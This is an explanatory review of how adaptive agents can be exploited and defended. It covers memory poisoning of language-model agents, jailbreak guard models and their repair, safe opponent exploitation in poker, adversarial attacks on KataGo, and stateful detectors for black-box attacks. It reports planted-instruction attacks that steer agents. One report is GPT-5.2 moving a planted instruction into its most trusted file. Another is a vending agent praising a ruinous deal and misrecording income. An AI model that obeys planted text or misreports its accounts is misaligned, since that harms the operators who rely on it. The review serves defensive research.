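Keeping a separate memory for each user stops one customer's false claim from affecting another customer's conversation, but it also stops the agent from using what it learned from one cheat against the next. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can still reach that memory through a web page or shared document that the user asks the agent to read.

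Some defences do little harm in ordinary use. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four of them on five long conversations that contained no attack. Using all four increased the amount of text processed by 4.5%, and none measurably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. One defence judged each note again at retrieval and withheld at least one note for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 withheld notes found good reason to drop only two. The check on sources never blocked anything because every message counted as the user's own, so this test doesn't contradict the serious drawback that Karunanidhi found.

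### Taking a lesson back

Telling an agent that it has learned something false may not be enough. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes agents that relapse after a correction because the false note is still in storage. Deleting the note is better, but copies may remain. Gadgil and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 didn't act on a planted instruction but moved it to the most trusted file in the workspace. According to earlier work cited in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), verified forgetting, or proof that nothing of a deleted record remains, is an open problem.

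Recording where each note came from makes bad notes easier to find. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that logs which agent wrote each note and every later change, so that an operator can isolate everything from one source. The system also lowers an agent's trust score if the agent behaves well for a while and then starts to contradict established notes. If nobody knows which source was bad, the operator can restore an old copy of the memory, but this also removes every true note made since.

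An expiry date works without anyone detecting the attack, but it deletes true and false notes alike. In MemoryDojo's mixed tasks, the planted text's influence faded in four of the five systems even without an expiry date. Letta kept the text in a section it always shows to the agent, and more than 30 tasks later the agent still did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of tasks.

### Does remembering an attack prevent the next one?

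Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, provide the best evidence that it can. Their system is a separate guard model that screens requests to an agent. It keeps notes on past attacks, each paired with a similar harmless request that it should allow. The researchers gave the guard notes on five kinds of attack, then sent it a stream of requests that mixed a sixth kind of attack with harmless requests. One version of the guard had a frozen memory and the other kept learning. The table compares the frozen guard with the learning guard at the end of the stream.

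| New kind of attack | Attacks admitted, frozen | Attacks admitted, learning | Harmless requests refused, frozen | Harmless requests refused, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Repeated refinement | 42.0% | 23.2% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Search over many wordings | 27.8% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Nested instructions | 31.2% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Altered characters | 33.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
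| Strategies built up over time | 53.4% | 39.9% | 4.5% | 9.4% |

Memory reduced repeat exploitation every time, but the guard also refused more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. For persuasion, if admitting an attack is as bad as refusing a harmless request, learning is worthwhile when more than about 23% of requests are attacks. If admitting an attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.3%.

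The guard had help that an exploited agent may lack. A separate model judged every interaction, and the researchers supplied the harmless request for each pair. The vending agent that praised a ruinous store-credit deal as brilliant would probably have recorded it as a good decision. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) cites earlier work which found that attacks succeed markedly more often when the agent's memory contains a record of a past successful attack. A note that doesn't identify the event as an attack may therefore help later attacks succeed.

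An attacker can also poison the guard's memory. When Choi and colleagues let an attacker write false notes directly into the memory, at a 20% poisoning rate, the guard refused 32.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.8%. Giving unvetted notes a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval brought that rate back to 10.8%. A similar attempt to make the guard let attacks through had almost no effect.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a similar benefit from memory. The same kind of attack kept succeeding when the memory was frozen, while the version that could update its memory improved as it added rules. Some agents write such rules unprompted. Gadgil and colleagues ran trials in which the same key-exposing instruction was present for two sessions, and GPT-5.5 removed the instruction in most of them. In the example they show, it replaced the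 instruction with a rule against revealing secrets.

### How often should an agent forget?

A reset removes a planted lesson and a useful one alike. Suppose that relearning the useful lessons after a reset costs L, that an attacker plants a false note with probability p in each session, and that the note costs h in every session until the next reset. If the agent clears its memory every k sessions, a planted note lasts (k + 1)/2 sessions on average. The expected loss per session is therefore

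L/k + p · h · (k + 1)/2,

which is smallest when k is about √(2L/(p · h)).

Suppose a shop's agent runs one session a day and relearning after its memory is cleared costs $20 (L). An attacker plants a false note about a discount on 1% of days (p), and the note costs the shop $50 a day (h) until it is cleared. Clearing the memory daily costs $20.50 a day on average, clearing it every nine days costs $4.72, and clearing it every 30 days costs $8.42. Confining adaptation to a single session is the best policy only if p · h is at least L. Here p · h is 50 cents, so a daily reset adds far more in relearning costs than it saves in prevented harm. But if the false note concerns a supplier's bank details and costs $5,000 a day, p · h is $50 and the agent's memory should be cleared daily.

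The formula treats p as constant, which may make frequent resets look better than they are. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini accepted every planted record when its memory was empty, but only 25% when its memory already held correct, relevant records. A customer who knows the agent forgets overnight can also return each morning and reuse the trick that worked the day before.

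The shop doesn't have to use the same interval for every note. It could keep a warning about a false discount claim for months, since a mistaken warning would at worst annoy some honest customers. It could discard bank details from an email at the end of the session unless someone has confirmed them with the supplier.

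## Can adaptation be given a guaranteed limit on losses?

Expiry dates and source checks reduce how long an agent acts on a bad lesson, but they don't limit how much it loses in that time. In games small enough to solve, an agent can adapt and still have a strict limit on its expected losses. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that it can win extra points from a flawed opponent without its expected payoff ever falling below the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured the opposite in 2011.

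### Risking only what the opponent gave away

The agent keeps a budget k, which starts at zero. In each round it may use any strategy with an exploitability of at most k, and it chooses the one that does best against its model of the opponent. After the round it updates the budget:

new k = k + u(σ, a) − v,

where σ is the mixture the agent used, a is the move the opponent made, u(σ, a) is what σ earns on average against that move, and v is the value of the game to the agent.

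With no budget, the agent has to play an equilibrium strategy. The budget starts to grow when the opponent makes a gift, meaning it plays a strategy that is not a best reply to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Against that equilibrium strategy, the opponent earns less than a best reply would, and the agent can risk the difference.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, passing, and a player who passed lost a third of a point to the opponent unless both passed. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each would still be perfect play, with a value of zero. If the agent plays this way in round 1 and the opponent passes, the agent's new budget is 0 + 1/3 − 0 = 1/3.

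If the agent expects paper in round 2, its best choice within this budget is to play scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. On average, this wins 2/3 of a point against paper and loses 1/3 against rock or scissors. If the opponent does play paper, k rises to 1, which lets the agent play scissors every time. If the opponent plays rock, k drops to 0 and the agent returns to playing each move one-third of the time. The opponent has then won back only what it gave away by passing.

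The update to k uses the agent's whole mixture, regardless of which move the agent drew. If it drew paper in round 2 and beat the opponent's rock, k would still fall to 0. Unlike gambling past winnings, this method separates gifts from luck.

Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the agent's expected winnings minus T · v equal the final value of k. The agent never risks more than k in a round, so k can't become negative, which guarantees expected winnings of at least T · v.

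In poker, the agent sees what its opponent did with the hand they held, but not what they would have done with other hands. The version Jeary and Turrini describe assumes that the opponent would have made the best possible reply in every situation the agent couldn't observe. The budget may therefore leave out some gifts, but it includes only gifts the opponent actually made.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, there are no gifts. The only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability one third. Every move scores zero against it on average, so no opponent can do worse against it than the value of the game. An opponent who plays paper a hundred times in a row is very easy to beat, but k stays at zero and the agent has to keep playing the equilibrium strategy.

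### Paying for the chance to adapt

In games without gifts, an agent can exploit its opponent only by risking points. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates how much it must risk in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. To earn λ points a round when its belief about the opponent is right, an agent has to risk losing λ when the belief is wrong. The risk is smaller relative to the gain in rock-paper-scissors, where a mix of scissors and paper can win twice as much against paper as it can lose against other moves.

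A developer can give the agent a budget to risk before play begins. Suppose an agent always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one, but starts with a budget of 5 points and plays each move with probability one third whenever its budget k is below 1. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it still wins 99 points in 100 rounds. Against an opponent who knows its rule, it loses five rounds and then stops adapting, so its expected loss is 5 points instead of 99. The multiplicative-weights learner had the same limit on its losses but won only 89 points against paper.

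The drawback is that the agent has no way to refill its budget in rock-paper-scissors once the opponent has taken it all. If an opponent tricks the agent for five rounds and then plays paper for the rest of the match, the agent wins nothing more, while the multiplicative-weights learner would win most of the remaining rounds.

An older rule, which Jeary and Turrini also describe, adds a small amount to the budget each round, such as 1/t in round t. This adds about 5 points over 100 rounds and 10 over 10,000, so the amount at risk per round shrinks towards zero. However, the proof of safety covers only infinitely long matches.

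*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies learners with two guarantees: they lose at most a constant amount compared with a chosen safe strategy, however long the match, and they have low regret compared with always playing any single move. An agent can have both if it finds out what each of its moves would have earned. If it sees only the result of the move it made, Lattimore proved earlier that it can't have both when the safe strategy is a single move. The new paper shows that it can when the safe strategy meets a certain condition. A shop agent usually sees only the result of its own offer, so if its safe policy is always to charge the list price, no learning method can give it both guarantees.

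### Hedging against a wrong model

A budget limits how much the agent may risk, but the agent still needs a strategy that earns a lot for that risk. One option is a restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the best possible reply to whatever the agent does. This produces an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and the best reply to the model at p = 1.

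If the model predicts paper every time in rock-paper-scissors, the restricted responses are as follows.

| p | Agent's strategy | Average if the model is right | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Scissors two-thirds of the time, paper one-third | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always scissors | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the risk. An opponent who sees the agent favouring scissors may switch to rock, so the agent protects itself by sometimes playing paper. It gives up little by doing this if the model is right, because paper ties with paper.

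According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), a restricted response is also the best reply to the model among all strategies whose exploitability stays within some limit. Choosing p therefore sets this limit, but its value depends on the game and the model, so an agent that sets p to 0.5 doesn't yet know how much it could lose.

Damer and Gini adapt the idea to games in which both sides can gain. The agent sets its confidence in its prediction and a safety margin for its own worst result. This is closer to a shop's situation, since the shop cares more about its own losses than about the customer's gains.

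Finding an exact restricted response is impractical for agents that control robots. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) addresses the problem that an agent which adapts to beat one opponent can overfit to that opponent and become easier for others to exploit. Shen and How train the agent against a regularised model of the opponent, which keeps it from fitting too closely to what it has just seen. This should reduce the risk, but developers still wouldn't know how much the agent could lose.

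### A standard for agents that start out flawed

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so poker programs solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game. The resulting strategy is strong but still somewhat exploitable, so an agent allowed no exploitability could not play even its starting strategy.

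Ge and colleagues propose a weaker standard called adaptation safety. If σ is the agent's starting strategy and σ′ is the adapted one, they require that

exploitability(σ′) ≤ exploitability(σ).

In their example, an agent plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, so its exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who always plays scissors wins 0.25 points a round. If the agent switches to rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, its exploitability is still 0.25, but it now wins 0.25 points a round against this opponent. It could win 0.5 points a round within the same limit by playing rock seven times in 12, scissors four times and paper once.

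The new strategy replaces the old flaw with a different one. An attacker who recalculates its best reply after every change can still win 0.25 a round indefinitely, but one who spent months training against the old flaw may have to start again, as some of the attackers in Go would have had to. Adaptation safety therefore helps most against opponents who adapt slowly.

Ge and colleagues' method, OX-Search, applies the standard in the middle of a poker hand. It recalculates the agent's strategy for the rest of the hand, with a separate constraint for every situation the opponent might be in. Each constraint prevents the opponent's best possible reply from earning more than it would have earned against the starting strategy. Within those constraints, OX-Search reduces the opponent's best result as much as it can, giving most weight to the situations that are likely under the model. If the model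 is wrong, some of that weight is misplaced, but the constraints still hold. Ge and colleagues report that in Leduc and a larger game called Flop Hold'em, OX-Search won more from its opponents than earlier methods did and was less exploitable.

Jeary and Turrini similarly change the running budget's update, replacing the value of the game with the starting strategy's worst-case average, here −0.25. If the opponent plays paper against the agent that favours paper, the agent scores zero on average, and its budget grows by 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Any opponent who doesn't fully exploit the flaw adds to the budget, even in rock-paper-scissors.

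This gives the agent much more freedom but greatly weakens the guarantee. An opponent could let the budget grow by playing harmlessly for half the match, then trick the agent into losing it. Over 100 rounds, the agent could expect to lose up to 25 points, as much as if the opponent had exploited the original flaw from the start.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's poker agent computes the worst case for each new strategy before using it. They tested it mainly on Leduc poker, which has six cards, two rounds of betting and 288 situations in which a player may have to act. The agent starts with a nearly perfect strategy and goes through three steps at hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 of an 800-hand match.

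The agent first tests whether the opponent deviates from equilibrium play. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by hand strength and whether the opponent is facing a raise, and tracks 30 frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds a weak hand to a raise. It gives each frequency a confidence interval that stays valid however often the agent checks the data. Under the paper's assumptions about the data, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever detecting a deviation that isn't there during a match against a fixed opponent.

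The agent acts on a frequency only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium figure. Under the paper's formula, the interval extends about 23 points either way after 100 observations. If an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time in some group and the opponent has folded 60 times out of 100, the interval runs from 37% to 83%. Its lower end is above 30%, so the agent accepts the deviation. It then assumes the opponent folds 37% of the time, the smallest deviation the interval allows.

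Next, the agent builds a candidate strategy by calculating a restricted response to this cautious model at one of seven values of p, from 0 to 0.9. It applies p, the probability that the opponent follows the model, separately at each decision rather than once per hand.

Finally, the agent works through the entire game to find the opponent's best possible reply to the candidate. If that reply would make the agent lose more than 0.15 chips a hand on average, the agent discards the candidate and keeps or lowers p. Otherwise it plays exactly the strategy it checked. The check doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a mistaken model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its average loss above the limit, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in advance.

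The researchers compared several rules against 24 artificial opponents. Half made one or two isolated blunders, and the rest were slightly wrong in many situations. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match and the highest exploitability of any strategy the agent used, both in chips per hand.

| Rule | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply, with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
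| All or nothing | 0.034 | Not computed |
| Best reply to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the worst-case check | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays equilibrium until it has proved, through a series of experimental hands, that exploiting the opponent is profitable, then switches fully to the best reply. The checked agent earned 6.2 times as much, partly because the all-or-nothing rule did so badly. Against some opponents, that rule never finished its experiments and kept taking losses from them. The checked agent earned about 18% of what an agent with full knowledge would have earned.

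The simple mixture used the same model of the opponent as the checked agent and earned slightly more, but its exploitability was 13.6 times the budget. This is because a best reply can be an extreme strategy even when the opponent is nearly perfect, and playing it half the time keeps half its exploitability, whereas a restricted response hedges within each hand.

The check added little to the winnings in this test. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 earned almost as much and stayed within the limit without being checked. On a smaller set of six opponents, though, setting p to 0.7 exceeded the limit by 65%. Without the check, there would be no way to tell in advance whether a chosen value of p would stay within the limit.

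### Tests against opponents who set traps

Li and Huang also tested the agent against three adaptive opponents in Leduc, five-rank Leduc, and Liar's Dice. One opponent calculated the best reply to each new strategy. Another showed an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then played the best reply. The third played an equilibrium strategy for half the match, then deviated. In all 36,000 hands, the agent's expected loss stayed within the limit it had computed, allowing 0.005 chips for rounding in the solver.

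Since the proof already guarantees this, the audit mainly shows that the program calculates its limits correctly. A comparison with an unlimited version of the agent better shows how much the limit helps. That version used the same statistical test, but switched to the full best reply once it detected a deviation. In Leduc, the opponent with the false weakness took 1.25 chips a hand from it, compared with 0.009 from the checked agent. The statistical test gave almost no protection from a deliberate trap because the opponent really had deviated when the test detected it, and stopped afterwards.

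The limit applies to each hand, so the possible loss grows with the length of the match. At 0.15 chips a hand, the agent's expected loss could in principle reach 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent has no expected loss relative to the value of the game, no matter how long it plays. Actual results will vary around these averages because of luck with the cards.

Such caution makes the agent slow to adapt. It needs about 1,000 observations to detect that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 for each group of decisions. In tests against the 12 opponents that made small errors in many situations, the agent began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

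Rare mistakes can be even harder to confirm. In the five-rank version of Leduc, the researchers created three opponents who blundered badly in a situation that seldom came up. With full knowledge of the blunder, the agent would have gained 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand, but it gained nothing in 800 hands because it saw the situation too rarely.

### Choosing from a small set of policies

Outside small games, agents in most settings can't calculate a new strategy during use. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead train several policies in advance and let the agent choose among them. They study simulated robots under attack by an adversary that falsifies their observations. Each robot attempts its task many times and keeps its scores from one attempt to the next.

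Liu and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee low regret in a reasonable time if it has to compete with every possible policy. In their proof, the attacker makes one situation look like another in which the same actions have completely different effects. The result may not apply if the attacker can make only small changes to the agent's observations and similar observations call for similar actions.

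Low regret becomes possible if the agent competes only with a small set. At the start of each run, it draws a policy by multiplicative weights, although it sees only the reward of the policy it used. To make up for this, it divides that reward by the probability of having chosen the policy, so that one good run with a rarely used policy counts for more. With K policies, T runs and H steps per run, each worth at most one point, the average regret per run is at most

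2H · √(K · ln K / T) + the gap,

where the gap is the most that the best possible policy could outscore the best one in the set against any attacker. With five policies and 800 runs, the first term is about 20% of the maximum score. With 100 policies it is over 150%, which guarantees nothing. A larger set usually has a smaller gap but takes longer to search.

To keep the set small, the researchers add policies one at a time, each time looking for one that does much better against some attacker than any policy already in the set. They also prove that some problems have no good small set. One such problem has only two situations and two actions, yet any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies, where H is the number of steps, leaves a gap of at least a quarter of a point. For a run of 20 steps, 2ᴴ is over a million.

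The robots needed far fewer. The table shows average scores over 50 runs for a set of five policies and for WocaR-PPO, the most robust of the three earlier methods under the strongest attack.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, no attack | Set of five, no attack | WocaR-PPO, strongest attack | Set of five, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
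| Halfcheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The prepared set scored higher than all three earlier methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered four kinds of attack and no attack. Under the strongest attack, the gains are convincing for Walker2d and Ant, but for the other two robots they are small relative to the variation between runs. A set of three policies was enough to improve on the earlier methods. Training took about twice as long, and the agent needed up to 800 runs to find the best policy for an unfamiliar attacker.

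Liu and colleagues also tested the strongest attack switching on and off, at regular intervals or at random, and the prepared set still had the highest average score. They didn't test an attacker who timed changes to mislead the agent about which policy was best. The regret bound covers any sequence of attacks, but it only compares the agent with the policies in its set, so it guarantees little if all of them do badly.

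### Agents whose worst case nobody can compute

Li and Huang's worst-case check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc poker, because the program can follow every possible continuation of the game. Nobody can do that for Go, and for a shop agent nobody can even list the opponent's moves, since a customer can write anything. Li and Huang limit their claims to games that a program can solve and leave larger ones to future work.

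Training an attacker cannot establish a guaranteed limit on an agent's losses. The guarantee requires an upper bound on what the agent can lose, and a successful attack gives only a lower bound. Even if months of training produce no successful attack, a better attacker may still exist.

Adaptation safety would permit almost any change to KataGo's strategy. The ring attacker won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, so hardly any strategy could be more exploitable. A useful standard would also have to limit losses to ordinary opponents. Otherwise, the agent could lose its skill at Go and still meet the standard.

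A loss budget transfers best, provided that something other than the model enforces it. If a payment system refuses any transaction that would bring a shop's concessions above $50 a day, the shop can't lose more than that in concessions, however persuasive its customers are. Establishing this limit doesn't require solving a game. But the system has to count every kind of concession, because when Anthropic's shop granted fewer discounts, it gave out more refunds and store credit.

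Letting the budget grow with the opponent's gifts is harder. In a zero-sum game, the agent knows what perfect play would have earned, but a shop doesn't know what its safe policy would have earned from a particular customer. The agent's records may also be wrong. The vending agent treated Ben's $1,000 as new cash, although he had paid it out of his store credit. If its budget had grown with the income in its notes, that sale would have given it another $1,000 to risk. A fixed budget avoids this problem. So does one that grows only with payments a bank has confirmed, though the shop would need a separate budget for each customer so that one couldn't take what the others had paid.

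A budget is also useless for harms that don't come in small amounts. An agent can give away a little money to test whether a customer is honest, but it can't reveal part of a private key as an experiment. The sensible budget for actions like that is zero, so no evidence gathered during the episode should lead the agent to take them.

A developer can easily add a waiting threshold to a deployed agent by requiring several independent cases before the agent changes a rule. But a customer with several accounts can fake those cases, as the opponent in Leduc faked a weakness. Like Ganzfried's test, the threshold is more useful for preventing the agent from overreacting to chance than for protecting it from deliberate deception.

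Waiting also costs money if the agent is already losing. If a false claim costs a shop $20 each time, an agent that needs 100 cases before it reacts will lose $2,000 first. The shop could set a low threshold for becoming stricter and a high one for relaxing. A customer could then easily make the agent stricter, so the stricter setting has to be acceptable to the shop, such as asking for proof of a promised discount.

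A prepared set of policies suits language-model agents fairly well. A developer could write three sets of instructions for the shop agent: one for normal trading, one that requires a manager to confirm every discount, and one that allows no discounts. Customers could influence which set the agent used, but they couldn't create a fourth. The developer could test each set before deployment, and would have far fewer behaviours to check than if the agent could rewrite its own rules.

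Those tests would cover only the tricks the developer thought of. The agent also needs at least one policy that withstands the trick it meets. If customers get free goods through refunds, a shop agent with three discount policies will keep losing money until someone gives it a refund policy.

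## Is it better to stop and repair the agent between episodes?

If the manager writes the refund policy after seeing the losses, the agent itself learns nothing from its customers, and the manager can test the policy before the next customer arrives. Customers have much less influence over an agent that changes only in this way. But the agent keeps making the same mistake until someone repairs it, and the repair has to work against more than the one trick that prompted it.

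### Nine rounds of repair

The most thorough test of repair comes from Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied how well retraining protected KataGo from the ring attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker.

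The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, using 8% as much computing as the defence. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It still won by capturing rings, with a slightly different method. The 92% probably applies only when KataGo searches lightly, since even the best ring attack on the same network did less well against deeper search. After the researchers disclosed their attacks, the developer added positions from those attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another attacker, which targeted larger rings, then beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

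Tseng and colleagues also ran repeated cycles of attack and repair to see whether the attacks would run out. In each of nine rounds, they first retrained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they retrained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. With moderate search, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo, or about 95% of the total.

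After the ninth round, the researchers trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the repaired program. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes another new attacker that won 91.5% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The attacker that had trained in every round did far better against deep search, winning 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. But it had also had about five times as much training as the first new attacker, so it is unclear how much following the repairs helped.

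The repairs therefore protected KataGo against new attackers, as long as it searched deeply. They also weakened its play. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the repaired one when each used 4,096 visits.

People also found the repaired program harder to beat. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the newer ring attacks by hand, but he won with a larger-ring version of the attack after only two failures.

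To a human player, the attackers' rings differ only in minor ways, and the defence is always to capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring. An amateur can do this almost every time. KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately without learning the general idea, so every repair left it vulnerable to another variation.

### Repairs that opponents can't steer

A repair is hard to manipulate if opponents can influence which part of the agent gets repaired but not what the new behaviour will be. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus, a poker program that worked this way. It beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em over 120,000 hands in 20 days.

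Like other poker programs, Libratus started with a strategy for a simplified version of the game, with fewer bet sizes. A program of this kind might treat a $101 bet as a $100 bet. This rounding is usually harmless, but a professional who found a bet size that the program handled badly could keep using it. Overnight, a component called the self-improver added missing bets to the simplified game and calculated a strategy for them. There were far too many to add them all, so it used the opponents' actual bets to choose which to add.

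Suppose the professionals spent a day making an unusual bet only with weak hands. A program that modelled its opponents would learn to treat the bet as a sign of weakness, and the professionals could exploit this the next day by making the same bet with their best hands. Libratus would instead calculate a better strategy for that bet size, assuming that opponents would use the bet as well as possible, so the false pattern wouldn't affect the result. The professionals could at most waste a night's computing by making bets they didn't intend to use again. But this approach also meant that Libratus gave up whatever it could have won by exploiting their real weaknesses.

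Libratus also recalculated its strategy in the middle of a hand. Earlier programs did this by assuming that the opponent was following the program's original strategy, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. In Libratus's calculation, the opponent can always decline to play on and receive a payoff equal to an estimate of what the hand was already worth. If each estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing the strategy only in the part of the game being recalculated.

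A shop could divide the work in the same way. Customers' requests would show the manager which situations the agent handles badly, such as refunds on opened goods. The manager would then set the rule based on the shop's own costs, not on what customers had claimed. KataGo's developers were in a weaker position than Libratus because nobody can calculate the right way to play around rings. They could only supply examples and hope the network would generalise.

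### Catching attackers while they practise

Someone has to notice an exploit before anyone can repair it, and attackers may be easiest to notice while they are still searching for a weakness. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applies this idea to image classifiers. An attacker who can't see a classifier's weights typically sends it an image, looks at the answer, changes the image slightly and tries again. A long series of nearly identical images is suspicious, even if each one looks harmless.

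A detector is stateful if it remembers earlier queries. Theirs works as follows:

1. A separate network E converts each image into a short list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, even if the attacker rotates or shifts one of them.
2. For each new image x, the detector finds the k most similar images x₁, …, xₖ that the same account has sent recently, and calculates the average distance

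   d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

3. If d(x) is below a threshold, the operator closes the account. It can do so after a random delay, so that the attacker can't tell which image triggered the alarm.

The classifier never changes, so the attacker's inputs can't train it. Chen and colleagues measure the detector's success by how many accounts an attacker has to open before finding an image that fools the classifier.

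Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would cause a false alarm. If each image has an independent 0.1% chance, an honest customer who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Closing accounts after a single alarm would drive away most heavy users, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. But lowering the rate would also make the detector miss more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

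The detector misses practice that happens elsewhere. An attacker can train a similar classifier, find an image that fools it, and send only that image to the real service. The Go attackers practised on their own copies of KataGo, so monitoring a Go server for suspicious games would not have revealed the attack until it was ready. Stateful detection therefore suits companies that keep their models private.

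### When the detector adapts as well

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence could update the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it, and cite Chen and colleagues' detector as a related approach. No published work seems to have tested this in Go. The closest evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023).

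The classifier's weights stay fixed, but a detector controls whether the service gives its true answer. If a new image is within a certain radius of the last one flagged as hostile, the service gives the second most likely answer instead. The simple detector uses a fixed radius, while the adaptive one sets the radius for each query using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained attackers to adjust their methods in a similar way. The table shows how often two kinds of attack, BAGS and HSJA, succeeded within 5,000 queries.

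| Attacker | Detector | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Trained | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed radius | 0% | 7% |
| Trained against this detector | Fixed radius | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against this detector | Adaptive, no further training | 30% | 2% |
| No further training | Adaptive, retrained against this attacker | 0% | 0% |
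| Both trained together, best case for the attacker | Adaptive | 5% | 23% |

The fixed radius seemed to work very well until attackers trained against it. The adaptive detector held up much better and reduced the classifier's accuracy on harmless images by at most about 0.3 percentage points. But whichever side had trained last tended to have the advantage, as in Go.

In the final tests, the adaptive detector responded to each new query but had finished training. The classifier behind it did not learn at any stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a defender could keep up by learning during a live attack.

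Giving a wrong answer has an advantage over refusing, because an attacker who is refused learns that it has been caught. But an honest user who triggers a false alarm also gets a wrong answer, with no warning. It would be hard to justify a shop agent deliberately giving false information to customers it suspects, so the agent would have to refuse openly and accept that attackers could learn from its refusals.

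### Repairing a safeguard after one attack

A guard model like Choi and colleagues' can protect a language model whose weights stay fixed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly developers could repair such a guard. The developers saw one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse.

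A language model summarised the trick in each example and wrote similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak. The researchers then trained the guard on these prompts and on ordinary requests. The repaired guard cut the success rate of the original jailbreaks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three models, and refused only slightly more harmless requests. Much of the improvement came from the generated prompts. Across the original and altered jailbreaks, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard trained only on the observed examples, and about 1.3% when all the generated prompts were added.

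Another repair, blocking telltale text patterns, also worked well against the original jailbreaks but lost more of its effect when the wording changed. The retrained guard seems to have learned something more general about each trick.

These results resemble KataGo's perfect record against the original ring attacker. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, for example by replacing one code with another, so the attackers had not studied the repaired guard. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew how the repair worked might design an attack around it. The models they tested are also old now. Choi and colleagues' more recent guard still let through about a third of persuasion attacks after adapting to them, although that study used different attacks and models.

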